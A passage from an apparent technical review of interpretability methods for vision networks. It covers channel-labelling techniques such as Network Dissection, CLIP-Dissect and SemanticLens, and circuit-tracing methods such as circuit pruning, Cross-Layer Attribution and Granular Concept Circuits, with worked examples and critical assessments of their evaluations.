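where $M_k(x)$ is the marked area in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the labelled area. Suppose that there are two images of 16 positions each, and that both contain a dog on grass:

| | Marked | Labelled "dog" | Both | Either |
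|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 3 | 11 |

The ratio for "dog" is 3/11, or 0.27. If grass covers eight positions in the first image and six in the second, and the remaining two marks fall on it, the ratio for "grass" is 2/17, or 0.12. The method therefore labels the channel "dog".

The cut-off of 0.04 looks low because the marked area is small by design. If a label covers 5% of all pixels and the marks cover 0.5%, the ratio cannot exceed 0.1 even when every mark falls inside the label.

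Bau and colleagues tested the labels on an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. People looked at the strongest regions in 15 images per channel and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The test included only channels for which people had agreed on a description, which left 194 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer. In that layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human ones, because Broden has few words for simple patterns. A channel that consistently detects something missing from Broden still gets a low score.

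Labelling single channels is only worthwhile if they are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of channels. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the last convolutional layer, which reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. Zhou's team later used the same kind of rotation as a control.

### Doing without labelled regions

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on pictures with captions. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption similar. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP to replace the annotations. Their method needs any set of images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. It computes how well each word fits each image, records the channel's mean activation for each image,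 and picks the word that best fits the images with the strongest responses. The score of word $t$ for channel $k$ is

$$\sum_i \log\bigl(1+q_{k,i}\,(p(t\mid x_i)-1)\bigr)-\log p(t)$$

where $p(t\mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP gives the word for image $x_i$. The weight $q_{k,i}$ falls from 0.998 for the channel's strongest image to 0.97 for its 100th, and is zero for all others. If a word doesn't fit the strongest image at all, it loses about 6.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the 100th image. The last term lowers the score of words that also fit the top images of other channels in the layer.

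Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on the final layer of ResNet-50, where the correct label for each unit is the name of its class. CLIP-Dissect picked the correct label from the 1,000 class names for 95.0% of units. Comparing the activations with CLIP's values by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, gave the correct label for only 15.9%. On a scene classifier, using Broden's images and words, CLIP-Dissect was right for 58.1% of units and Network Dissection for 43.8%. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

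Final-layer units are unusually easy to label because training pushes each of them towards one named class. For hidden channels, two evaluators judged whether the label matched the ten images that activated the channel most strongly, counting "yes" as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5. The average over 500 channels was 0.655. It was highest in the first layers of the two networks, at about 0.8, and lowest in a middle layer of the scene classifier, at 0.41. In a larger study, paid raters gave the labels an average of 3.57 out of 5, but they gave randomly chosen words 2.61, so ratings like these make labels look better than they are.

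The method makes some errors because it ignores where in the image a channel responds. It labelled one first-layer channel "zebra" when the channel probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. Someone searching for "stripes" would not find the channel labelled "zebra".

CLIP-Dissect also describes only the strongest responses. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled images with weaker responses, the labels matched the top 0.1% of images quite well but were often only loosely related to images from the top 1% and 5%. This can happen even when the label is right, because each class makes up only 0.1% of ImageNet's validation images, so a perfect detector for one class would run out of matching images beyond that point. But a researcher who sees only the top images cannot tell a perfect detector from a channel that also responds moderately to many other things.

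Oikarinen and Weng estimate that 20 to 30% of the channels they examined match no simple description. The estimate depends on a cut-off, which they chose so that the labels above it would score at least 0.75 on average. Labels below it still scored 0.53, so some of the channels counted as uninterpretable do have a usable label.

### Writing descriptions and checking them

A method that picks words from a list cannot describe a channel if no entry on the list fits. MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, generates its own phrases. It was trained on the human captions discussed at the start. There are over 50,000 of these, according to *DeViL* (2023), a later method trained on the same data. MILAN receives the same kind of highlighted images that the paid workers saw and searches for a description that is likely for these images but unlikely in general.

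In Oikarinen and Weng's comparison, MILAN's labels were sometimes very accurate but often too general, such as "vehicles" for a bus channel. For the final layer of ResNet-50, they measured how close in meaning each method's labels were to the class names, with 1 for identical text. MILAN scored 0.28, Network Dissection 0.30, and CLIP-Dissect, using its list of common words, 0.53. CLIP-Dissect is their own method, but the class names at least provide an objective answer.

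MAIA, an agent from 2024, tests its descriptions of channels before reporting them. It uses a language model that can also process images. The model receives a question about a channel and a set of tools, such as one that retrieves strongly activating images and one that crops them. It writes code to call these tools, forms a hypothesis, then tests and revises it over several rounds. For example, if the images that activate a channel most strongly all show dogs on grass, the agent can crop out the grass and check whether the channel still responds.

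These experiments make MAIA expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that describing 100 randomly chosen channels from the last stage of ResNet-50 with GPT-4o cost about $65, including second attempts for about ten channels that got no description from the first run. At that rate, describing all 26,560 filters would cost about $17,000. The researchers also tried three open models, which failed to write working code or lost track of the images. MAIA is therefore better suited to checking a short list of channels than to producing one.

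### Searching by meaning with SemanticLens

Once a channel has been reduced to a word, a search for a related word may miss it. SemanticLens, a system from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, instead gives each channel an embedding in the same space as images and text:

1. Find the images to which the channel responds most strongly. About 30 are enough for a stable result on ImageNet.
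2. Crop each image to the part that caused the response. A method called *concept relevance propagation* traces the response back to the pixels, and the system cuts away those with less than 1% of the highest value.
3. Compute the embedding of each crop with a model like CLIP and average the results.

To search for a phrase, the system computes its embedding $v$ and gives channel $k$, with embedding $\vartheta_k$, the score

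$$a_k=\cos(\vartheta_k,v)-\cos(\vartheta_k,v_0)$$

where $\cos$ is cosine similarity and $v_0$ is the embedding of an empty phrase such as "an image of a". If a channel has a similarity of 0.27 to "an image of a watermark" and 0.22 to the empty phrase, its score is 0.05. The slow steps happen only once per network, and each search afterwards just compares lists of numbers. The query can also be an image.

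Dreyer and colleagues tried this on ResNet50v2, a version of ResNet-50 trained for longer. Searching for "watermark" found channels that respond to watermarks and other text overlaid on an image. Earlier researchers had discovered these channels more or less by chance. The top two channels for "person" responded to hijabs and to dark skin. The network had also learned less obvious concepts, including bioluminescence and harbour scenes typical of Hamburg.

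The same scores can label every channel from a list of concepts and show how many channels match each concept. Of the 2,048 channels in the last layer, 146 matched "dog", far more than any other concept. No channel matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, which Dreyer and colleagues interpret as a gap in the network's knowledge. However, a network could recognize a breed from a combination of channels for horns, coat and colour, so failing to find a channel is weaker evidence than finding one.

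Every search returns a top result, even if the network has nothing relevant. One safeguard is to reject low scores, and in one analysis the researchers ignored all labels that scored below 0.025. Another is to measure how similar a channel's crops are to one another, since an average of unrelated images describes none of them. Dreyer and colleagues define a channel's *clarity* as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of its $m$ crops:

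$$\text{clarity}_k=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of crop $i$. In studies with more than 200 participants, clarity and the system's other measures of interpretability correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. A low value can mean that the channel is polysemantic, or that it responds to something too abstract for the crops to look alike.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in August 2025. Fraunhofer HHI, the research institute where it originated, offers an online demo of the search.

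### Testing labels with generated images

Most hidden channels have no official correct label, but one can test whether a label predicts the channel's behaviour. Dreyer and colleagues adapted such a test from *CoSy* (2024). They had an image generator produce 40 pictures for every label and recorded channel $k$'s average response $r_k(t)$ to the pictures for label $t$. The score of the label is

$$\phi=\frac{r_k(t)-\min_u r_k(u)}{\max_u r_k(u)-\min_u r_k(u)}$$

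where $u$ runs over all the labels. If the averages range from 0 to 8 and the pictures for the chosen label produce 6, the score is 0.75. The table shows the mean scores for 200 last-layer channels in each of two networks, using three lists of labels. INVERT is another method that requires annotated images.

| Network and labels | Random | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
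| ResNet50v2, object parts and attributes | 0.129 | 0.279 | 0.448 | 0.488 |
| ResNet50v2, Broden | 0.086 | 0.343 | 0.490 | 0.448 |
| ResNet50v2, ImageNet classes | 0.055 | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.754 |
| VGG-16, object parts and attributes | 0.240 | 0.382 | 0.476 | 0.508 |
| VGG-16, Broden | 0.196 | 0.465 | 0.493 | 0.394 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet classes | 0.179 | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.635 |

No method was best throughout. SemanticLens did best with labels for parts, probably because it crops the images. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.588 and SemanticLens 0.542 on average across five networks and all three lists, using the best settings for each method. The advantage of SemanticLens is therefore what one can do with its embeddings rather than more accurate labels.

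In the first stage of ResNet50v2, random labels scored between 0.48 and 0.51, and SemanticLens's labels between 0.51 and 0.58. With these lists, its labels for early channels were hardly better than chance. The lists may lack words for what early channels detect.

The test checks whether a label's images produce a strong response, but not whether other images do, so the label "cat" would score well for a channel that responds to both cats and cars. Labels with different meanings can also score equally. In an example from *LINE* (2026), which has a language model propose and refine descriptions over several rounds, "python" from CLIP-Dissect and "turtle" from INVERT both get a CoSy score of 0.99 for the same channel. This score measures how well the channel's response separates the label's images from others. LINE summarizes the channel as "snake", so "turtle" is presumably wrong.

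Other methods change which evidence goes into a description. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) clusters the images that activate a channel most strongly, proposes a concept for each cluster and verifies it, so one channel can have several labels. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds contrasting examples to the evidence. *What is Missing?* (2026) deals with channels that respond when a concept is absent. The top images for such a channel may have nothing visible in common, so a method that describes what they show would probably fail.

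### Finding out whether the network uses the channel

A search for "snow" would find the snow detector from the earlier example whether or not any later layer used it.

Labels alone are also a poor guide to how channels are connected. Oikarinen and Weng report that channels connected by large weights tend to represent similar concepts, but the correlation between weight and similarity of meaning in ResNet-50's final layer was 0.12. This is reliable over two million weights but accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation. They also took the channel in the last hidden layer that contributed most to each answer and guessed the image's class from that channel's label. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels and 3.4% with Network Dissection's. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right for 0.1%, so the labels of influential channels carry information about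 the answer, but an influential channel often represents something other than the class.

SemanticLens therefore combines its labels with an effect score. Concept relevance propagation can trace either a single channel's response or a class score back through the network. Tracing the class score gives each channel a share of the credit for the prediction. A researcher can then search for a concept and keep only the channels that contribute to that class.

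Dreyer and colleagues used this to audit how ResNet50v2 recognizes an ox. They wrote one list of legitimate features, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and another of things that tend to appear alongside oxen in photographs, such as palm trees. The system compared every last-layer channel with both lists and displayed the results with the channel's relevance. Several relevant channels matched carts, palm trees or Indian people, who often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen at work. Relevant channels that match neither list are worth inspecting by hand, since they may represent something the researcher did not expect.

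They then generated images that contained these features but no ox. When an image had only one of the features, a photograph of a real ox got a higher "ox" score from the network in more than 98% of comparisons. With all three features, the figure fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for over half of the images. The features therefore influence the answer, but no single one was usually enough to make an image score as high as a real ox.

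In a similar audit of 26 other classes, every class had relevant channels that matched no legitimate feature. Channels for snow contributed to "shovel", and channels for children contributed to "screwdriver". These results depend on which features the researchers counted as legitimate, and a network that uses snow as one clue among many is not necessarily unreliable.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the effect of acting on such an audit in a medical network. They used a version of CLIP trained on skin images to examine a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. They found channels for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. The plaster and red-skin channels contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma", although neither feature should affect a diagnosis.

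Of the 512 last-layer channels, the researchers removed 40 that matched such features. Accuracy improved slightly on images without these features, but the network remained highly sensitive to them. When the researchers added a red tint to images of other conditions, accuracy still fell by more than 20%. The remaining channels presumably also carried information about redness, so the search had found only some of the channels that the network used to detect it. Retraining the network on images with artificial rulers, plasters and red tints reduced the sensitivity much more than removing channels did.

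## Tracing connected channels across layers

Most of the methods so far return a list of channels, which leaves out how those channels are connected. One example is the car detector that Olah and colleagues traced by hand in InceptionV1, channel 447 of layer mixed4c. According to *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), the three channels in the previous layer with the largest weights into it respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights in the kernels also depend on position. Windows raise the car detector's response if they are in the upper part of the region it covers, and wheels raise it if they are in the lower part. A list of these four channels would be the same if wheels raised the response in the upper part instead, or if windows suppressed it.

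Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, point out that the hand-drawn circuit ignores all the other connections into the car detector, which come from the remaining 509 channels in mixed4b. Researchers still need to justify leaving these out and measure how much of the detector's response remains without them. The circuit also goes back only one layer, so it doesn't explain how the network detects wheels. Extending it towards the image by hand soon becomes impractical. In one common version of AlexNet, for example, a third-layer channel takes input from 192 channels, and each of those takes input from 64, so more than 12,000 kernels can affect it.

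*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) distinguishes circuits made of components, such as channels, from circuits made of connections. Components show which information the network encodes, and connections show how it passes that information on. The difference matters for polysemantic channels. If one channel helps recognize both cats and cars, removing it impairs recognition of both, but removing one of its connections may impair only one. Summit's class graph also contains connections, but Summit selects them by the size of their positive contributions, not by their effect on the output.

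Żukowska and colleagues study vision transformers, which use attention instead of convolutions. They test one connection at a time, replacing its value with the value from a copy of the image in which software has painted over the object. If the class score hardly changes, they drop the connection. Testing connections individually is feasible because they treat large parts of the network as single components, which leaves roughly 2,000 connections in a standard model. ResNet-50 has millions of kernels, so methods for convolutional networks have to estimate the effects or search only part of the network.

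### Keeping only the kernels that one channel needs

*Circuit pruning*, the method of Hamblin and colleagues, starts from one channel and looks for a small set of kernels that is enough to reproduce its responses. If $f(\theta;x_i)$ is the channel's response to image $x_i$ in the full network, the aim is to minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|f(\theta;x_i)-f(\bar\theta;x_i)\right|$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the kernels and $\bar\theta$ for a version that keeps at most $\kappa$ of them and sets the rest to zero. The surviving kernels keep their original weights. Pruning for speed usually involves retraining the network after each round of deletions, but retraining could create a circuit that was not there before. It also usually deletes whole filters. Hamblin and colleagues delete kernels because each kernel is one line in the diagram they want to draw.

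Trying every possible set is out of the question. There are about $4\times10^{43}$ ways to choose 13 kernels from 12,864. The researchers therefore give each kernel its own score and keep the highest-scoring ones. Their preferred score, *ActGrad*, uses the map that a kernel contributes to its filter's sum, $a_{k,c}=W_{k,c}*a_c$:

$$S_{k,c}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{y,x}\left|a_{k,c}(y,x)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{k,c}(y,x)}\right|$$

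Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map, and the score for a set of images is the sum of the individual images' scores. When the target channel produces a map instead of one number, $f$ is the sum of the map's absolute values.

This is the activation-times-gradient estimate that Molchanov and colleagues used for pruning, with two changes. The target is one channel's response instead of the network's error, and the formula takes the absolute value at every position before averaging. Suppose a kernel contributes 3 at one position and −3 at another, and the gradient is 0.5 at both. The products, 1.5 and −1.5, would cancel if summed, but their absolute values average 1.5. Kernels that inhibit the target channel can therefore score as high as kernels that excite it.

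As with whole channels, one forward and one backward pass per image are enough to score every kernel. Ranking kernels by the size of their weights would take even less computation, but it can select kernels that hardly affect the target. For example, a kernel with large weights might contribute 5 to its filter. If the filter affects the target only through a weight of 0.01, the gradient is 0.01 and the kernel scores 0.05. A kernel with smaller weights that contributes 1, with a gradient of 0.8, scores 0.8.

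### How small the circuits can get

Hamblin and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet-18. They also tested a second AlexNet, trained further with a penalty that pushed unneeded kernels towards zero, which reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 56.6% to 53.0%. In each network they chose 60 random filters as targets, spread evenly from the third convolutional layer to the last, and scored the kernels on 2,000 images, two from each class. They then extracted circuits at 13 levels of sparsity, keeping between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels that lead to the target. For each circuit, they measured the absolute correlation between the target's original responses and its responses in the circuit.

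ActGrad was compared with two other gradient scores. SNIP multiplies the gradient by a kernel's weights instead of its activations. FORCE uses the SNIP score but deletes the kernels in ten rounds and recomputes the scores after each one. All three preserved the responses about equally well, with a slight advantage for ActGrad at some sizes. All did better than weight size, even in the penalized AlexNet, where small weights should be a good sign that the network doesn't need a kernel. But a kernel that the network needs can still be useless to a particular channel.

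Surprisingly, FORCE had no clear advantage, even though recomputing the scores should help when two kernels can replace each other, as with the two snout detectors in the dog example. Hamblin and colleagues note that each round approximates the result of the round before, so errors may accumulate.

The correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers computed them on the same images they used to choose the kernels. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so a circuit could score 1 even if its responses were ten times weaker than the originals.

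The researchers extracted circuits for all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet, and could reduce some much further than others. In the penalized version, every channel still had a correlation above 0.99 when half of its kernels were kept. With a fifth or fewer, some channels degraded quickly, while a few were still accurate with 0.1%. A single cut-off for a whole network would therefore make some circuits inaccurate and leave others larger than necessary.

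ActGrad scores each kernel separately, so the kernels it selects for a very small circuit may also not connect to one another. In the penalized AlexNet, 6% of the circuits had no unbroken path from the image to the target when 1% of the kernels remained. This rose to 30% when 0.5% remained and 81% when 0.1% remained. Connected circuits can still contain dead ends, which can be deleted from the diagram without changing what the circuit computes. Hamblin and colleagues also delete filters that have lost all their kernels, although each still outputs its constant $b_k$. Removing these filters affected the responses only when fewer than 10% of the kernels remained, and usually not by much.

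The scores can also be rescaled within each layer to change the balance between layers. Without rescaling, circuits that kept 10% of the kernels included almost the entire first layer. Rescaling reduced the share of first-layer kernels kept to between 35% and 60%. This improved some circuits and made others worse, so the results don't support a general rule about whether to rescale.

Channel 56 in AlexNet's third layer is the most striking example. Just 13 of the 12,864 kernels that precede it are enough for a circuit whose responses correlate highly with the channel's original ones, and the whole circuit fits in one diagram. The thickest connections suggest a simple explanation, that the channel detects a magenta dot in the middle right of the region it covers, although its feature visualization in the full network suggests something far more complex. Channels this simple are probably rare,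 because the circuit keeps only about 0.1% of the kernels, and most circuits of that relative size in the penalized AlexNet were disconnected.

### Separate circuits for separate images

The scores depend on the images, so the method can also find the kernels that contribute most to a channel's response to one kind of image. Hamblin and colleagues used it to study polysemantic channels. For example, channel 9 in the fifth layer of the penalized AlexNet responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. These images might share a feature that people overlook, or the channel might receive the results of two separate computations.

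If terriers and cylinders shared a feature, a circuit extracted for terriers should also reproduce the response to cylinders. The researchers extracted circuits of 70 sizes for each kind of image, from 50% of the kernels down to 0.5%. As the circuits shrank, each stopped responding to the other kind of image before it stopped responding to its own. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer but diverged in later layers.

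As a control, the researchers mixed the images, split them randomly in half and extracted a circuit for each half. The two circuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the responses to both halves. The difference between the terrier and cylinder circuits is therefore not just a side effect of using different images. A channel that responds to monkey faces and written text also split into two circuits. These results are good evidence that each of these two channels performs separate computations, but they don't show how common such channels are, because the researchers had searched for channels whose top images fell into distinct clusters.

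Extracting circuits can also separate the parts of a channel that is not polysemantic. Channel 53 in AlexNet's fourth layer responds to concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues drew quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations, and extracted a circuit for a single arc. That circuit also responded to arcs of other sizes, but not to arcs in other orientations. Two circuits for different orientations shared less than 10% of their kernels. The channel therefore seems to combine separate detectors for arcs in different orientations, each of which works at several sizes.

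Right-angled corners lowered the channel's response, and the researchers could also extract circuits for this effect. It may keep the channel from responding to squares. A method that considers only positive contributions would miss this inhibition.

### Selecting channels that influence one another

Circuit pruning requires a target channel. *Cross-Layer Attribution*, from Rajaram and colleagues, requires only a few images of a concept and a list of layers. It scores the connection from channel $m$ in one layer to channel $n$ in the next by

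$$A_{m\to n}=\frac1N\sum_{x}\,|a_m(x)|\;\frac{\partial\lVert a_n(x)\rVert_2}{\partial a_m(x)}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $\lVert a_n(x)\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares over channel $n$'s map. The score is high when $m$ responds strongly to the images and a stronger response from $m$ would increase the response of $n$. A channel that suppresses $n$ gets a negative score, so the method tends to leave inhibitory channels out. The published pseudocode doesn't specify how to combine the positions within $m$'s map. Adding up the products would be the natural choice.

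The scores for two consecutive layers form a table called an *attribution matrix*, with a row for every channel in the first layer and a column for every channel in the second. The method then selects $k$ channels in each layer:

1. In the first layer, choose the $k$ channels with the highest total attribution to the whole next layer.
2. In each later layer, choose the $k$ channels that receive the most attribution from the channels already chosen in the layer before.
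3. Go backwards from the second-to-last layer to the first. In each layer, choose again, this time taking the $k$ channels with the most attribution to the chosen channels in the following layer.
4. Go forwards again as in step 2. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the selection stops changing.

Take two layers with three channels each, and suppose that we want one channel per layer:

| | X | Y | Z | Total |
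|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| b | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Channel a has the highest total, so it is the first guess. Its strongest connection is to X, so X is the choice for the second layer. Going backwards, b has the highest attribution to X, at 8 compared with 4 for a, so b replaces a. The strongest connection from b is also to X, so another round changes nothing and the result is b and X. The refinement has replaced a channel that influences everything a little with one that strongly influences X.

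The result can still depend on the first guess. If b's attribution of 8 were to Y instead of X, the first guess would again be a and X. No other channel has any attribution to X, so the method would stop there and miss the strongest connection in the table. With three or more layers, the procedure might never settle. Each step considers only one neighbouring layer, so some attribution matrices make the selection alternate forever between two circuits. A practical implementation should limit the number of rounds.

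### Recovering the car circuit

Rajaram and colleagues tested whether the method would find the hand-traced car circuit. They gave it 100 ImageNet photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and asked for five channels each from mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. The 15 channels it selected, out of 1,552 in those layers of the published architecture, included all four from the original circuit. Five channels chosen at random from mixed4b's 512 would include the three for windows, wheels and car bodies about once in two million tries.

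A simple ranking by activation might also have beaten chance by finding the same channels, since photographs of cars activate car detectors. The researchers therefore also measured how much the network's output depended on the circuit. They replaced the activations along every path in it with those from a photograph of bananas, then recorded how much the class probabilities for sports cars changed. The probabilities changed more than they did for circuits chosen by weight size, by attribution from the class scores, or at random. That experiment did not include a ranking by activation, but the next one did.

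For that experiment, the researchers built a dataset called CatFish. Each of its 20 classes combines two ImageNet classes from a set of ten. An image of the class "tabby-pajama", for example, shows a tabby cat and a pair of pajamas side by side on a plain background. The researchers adapted InceptionV1 to recognize these combinations, a task that encourages the network to detect the two parts first.

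They then searched the last three layers for the channels behind each part. For "tabby", they gave the method 25 images that each contained two tabbies. To test a circuit, they set its channels in the first of these layers to zero, computed the next layer, and restored every channel there outside the circuit. This removes only the influence of the circuit's channels on one another. If the circuit is right, accuracy should fall only for classes that contain a tabby.

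Removing random channels or those with the largest weights had almost no effect. Removing the most active channels considerably reduced accuracy on the affected classes, and removing the circuits from Cross-Layer Attribution reduced it much more. In both cases, accuracy on the other classes rose slightly because the network stopped predicting the affected classes by mistake. The two sets of channels overlapped little, so many of the most active channels had little influence on the output.

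The comparison favours Cross-Layer Attribution because the method selects channels by their influence on other selected channels, which is the only influence the test removes. If a highly active channel affects the answer through channels outside the selected set, restoring those channels hides the effect. Ranking by weight size was also a weak competitor because it had no known detector to start from, as Olah's team did, and without one the weights contain no information about tabbies.

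The network's errors are more convincing evidence than the comparison. After the researchers removed the circuit for "sports car", the network still recognized the loafer in images of sports cars and loafers, and was about equally likely to predict any of the classes that include a loafer. We would expect this if the circuit carries information about the car and little else. Circuits in ordinary networks may be harder to separate, because the CatFish classes were designed to have two distinct parts.

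### Removing a response to misleading text

Rajaram and colleagues also tried the method on CLIP, which often classifies an image by the text in it rather than by the object it shows. For example, it may classify an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. The researchers collected photographs of red and green traffic lights and added text that named the wrong colour. CLIP's accuracy on these images was 3%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two colours, so its answer matched the text almost every time.

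One experiment used 50 images to find the circuit of channels that process text. Setting these channels to zero, while keeping the channels outside the circuit at their original values, raised accuracy on images with misleading text to 87%. This removed only 6% of the connections in the layer.

The 87% result is for CLIP's third layer. The researchers tried three layers and various circuit widths, so the figure may partly reflect a lucky choice of settings. It also covers only one task with two possible answers. Anyone using the edited network for other tasks would have to check what else it had lost, such as the ability to read signs.

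The main limitation that Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge is that the user has to set the number of channels per layer, $k$, even though a concept may need two channels in one layer and 20 in the next. However, the choice of $k$ doesn't change the selection much. When they increased $k$ step by step and computed the circuit from scratch each time, the intersection over union between consecutive circuits never fell below 0.85.

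### Finding several circuits for one image

Cross-Layer Attribution returns a single circuit for all its input images. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) instead returns a separate circuit for each concept in a single image. For a photograph labeled "scoreboard" in ImageNet, it found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

The starting points, called *root nodes*, are channels for which the image ranks among the top 1% of all images by activation. From each root node, the method works forward one layer at a time. It uses two scores to decide which channels to connect. The first, the *neuron sensitivity score*, comes from an actual ablation. The method sets the source channel to zero and records how much each channel $i$ in the next layer loses:

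$$S_{NS}(i)=\frac{\max(0,\,a_i-\hat a_i)}{\sum_j\max(0,\,a_j-\hat a_j)}$$

where $a_i$ is the channel's normal response and $\hat a_i$ is its response without the source. Suppose that four channels respond with 10, 6, 3 and 2, and that removing the source changes these values to 4, 5, 3 and 4. The losses are 6, 1, 0 and −2, and the scores are 0.86, 0.14, 0 and 0. The fourth channel responds more strongly without the source, so the source inhibits it, but the formula treats this as no connection.

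Each source's scores add up to 1, so they show how its influence is distributed but not how large it is. If all the losses in the example were a thousand times smaller, the scores would be the same. A source with almost no influence can therefore have connections that look strong.

The second score is meant to remove connections between channels that respond to unrelated things. The *semantic flow score* is the share of the source's top-activating images that also appear among the target's:

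$$S_{SF}=\frac{|T_{source}\cap T_{target}|}{|T_{source}|}$$

where $T$ is the set of a channel's top images. If the source has 50 top images and 20 of them are also top images for the target, the score is 0.4.

A connection must pass a threshold on both scores. For sensitivity, Kwon and colleagues set the threshold automatically with *peaks over threshold*, a statistical method for studying rare, large values. It fits a standard curve to the amounts by which scores exceed a high percentile, then uses the curve to identify exceptionally large scores. The user still has to choose the percentile. Kwon and colleagues tried values from 60 to 95 and report that the choice had little effect on how much damage removing the circuits did. They recommend 90 to 95, since lower values may add redundant circuits and take more computing time.

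For semantic flow, the threshold is the average score over all channels in the next layer, which can be too strict or too lenient. If a wheel detector's top images are close-ups of bicycles and a car detector's are whole cars, the score would be zero, and the method would drop a connection that Olah's team found essential. If each channel has 50 top images out of 50,000, two unrelated channels share only 0.05 images on average. The threshold could then be below one image, so a single shared image would be enough to connect two channels.

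Each channel that passes both thresholds becomes a new source, and the search continues until it finds no further connections. In ResNet-50, one circuit for a photograph of a peacock begins with a channel for broad areas of blue. It continues through channels for blue scales and other blue textures to one for blue patterns on decorative objects. The semantic flow score favours sequences like this, in which the concept becomes more specific but remains recognizable.

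### Testing the granular circuits by deletion

Kwon and colleagues ran the method on 100 random ImageNet images and removed every channel in the circuits it found. For comparison, they removed the same number of random channels, or the same number from outside the circuits. The table gives the average class score in four convolutional networks.

| Channels removed | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 |
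|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| In the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

On average, removing the circuits lowered the score by 8.6, compared with 2.4 for random channels. The fifth main network, a vision transformer called ViT, was evaluated by accuracy because transformers rescale their activations, which can hide changes in the scores. Removing the circuits reduced accuracy from 76.6% to 58.5%, while removing random channels left it at 77.2%. Two other transformers lost even more accuracy.

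The circuits clearly contain channels that the networks need for these images. But every circuit starts from channels that respond unusually strongly to the image, and removing such channels would probably do more damage than removing random ones, even without any tracing. Comparing the circuits with an equal number of the most active channels would show how much the tracing adds.

In a separate experiment, Kwon and colleagues compared individual connections from the granular circuits with those from Cross-Layer Attribution in the last block of ResNet-50. They removed connections in order of their scores, then started again and added them in the same order. Performance changed slightly faster with Cross-Layer Attribution's ranking, so its gradient-based scores were at least as good at identifying the most influential connections. Removing the granular circuits' connections caused a larger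 total drop in performance, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to the additional concepts these circuits cover.

In a study with 33 participants, over 90% found the connections appropriate. Participants rated the circuits' relevance to the image at 3.65 out of 5, possibly because many circuits represent the background instead of the main object.

Having several circuits for an image, instead of a single merged one, helps find the cause of an error because it can separate the evidence for competing answers. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. The researchers tested each of the image's circuits by switching it off and by doubling its activations. Switching off a circuit whose top images resembled soccer balls raised the score for "schipperke", as did amplifying a circuit for black objects and dogs.

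### Choosing between the three methods

| | Circuit pruning | Cross-Layer Attribution | Granular Concept Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One channel and a set of images | Images of a concept and a list of layers | One image or several |
| Result | The kernels that reproduce the channel's response | A fixed number of channels per layer, with scored connections | Several branching circuits, one per root node |
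| Main computation | One forward and one backward pass per image | A gradient for every channel in each later layer, for every image | Top images for every channel, then one ablation per source channel |
| Settings to choose | Number of kernels, scaling between layers | Layers, channels per layer | Cut-off for root nodes, percentile, number of top images |
| Inhibition | Included | Mostly left out | Left out |

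All three methods need a manageable amount of compute. Circuit pruning has to score the kernels again for each target channel, but Hamblin and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics card. For the car circuit, Cross-Layer Attribution needs gradients for the 1,040 channels in mixed4c and mixed4d on each of 100 images, or 104,000 gradients in total, but each one goes back through only one layer. Granular Concept Circuits need an initial pass over a large dataset to find every channel's top images. After that, each ablation only recomputes the next layer, and the method reuses connections it has already computed.

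Circuit pruning is the best choice for someone who has already found an interesting channel, perhaps with one of the rankings, and wants to know how the network computes it. It also comes closest to a strict test of *faithfulness*. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the network performs almost as well when it can use only that circuit:

$$M(E)-M(E_C)\le\varepsilon$$

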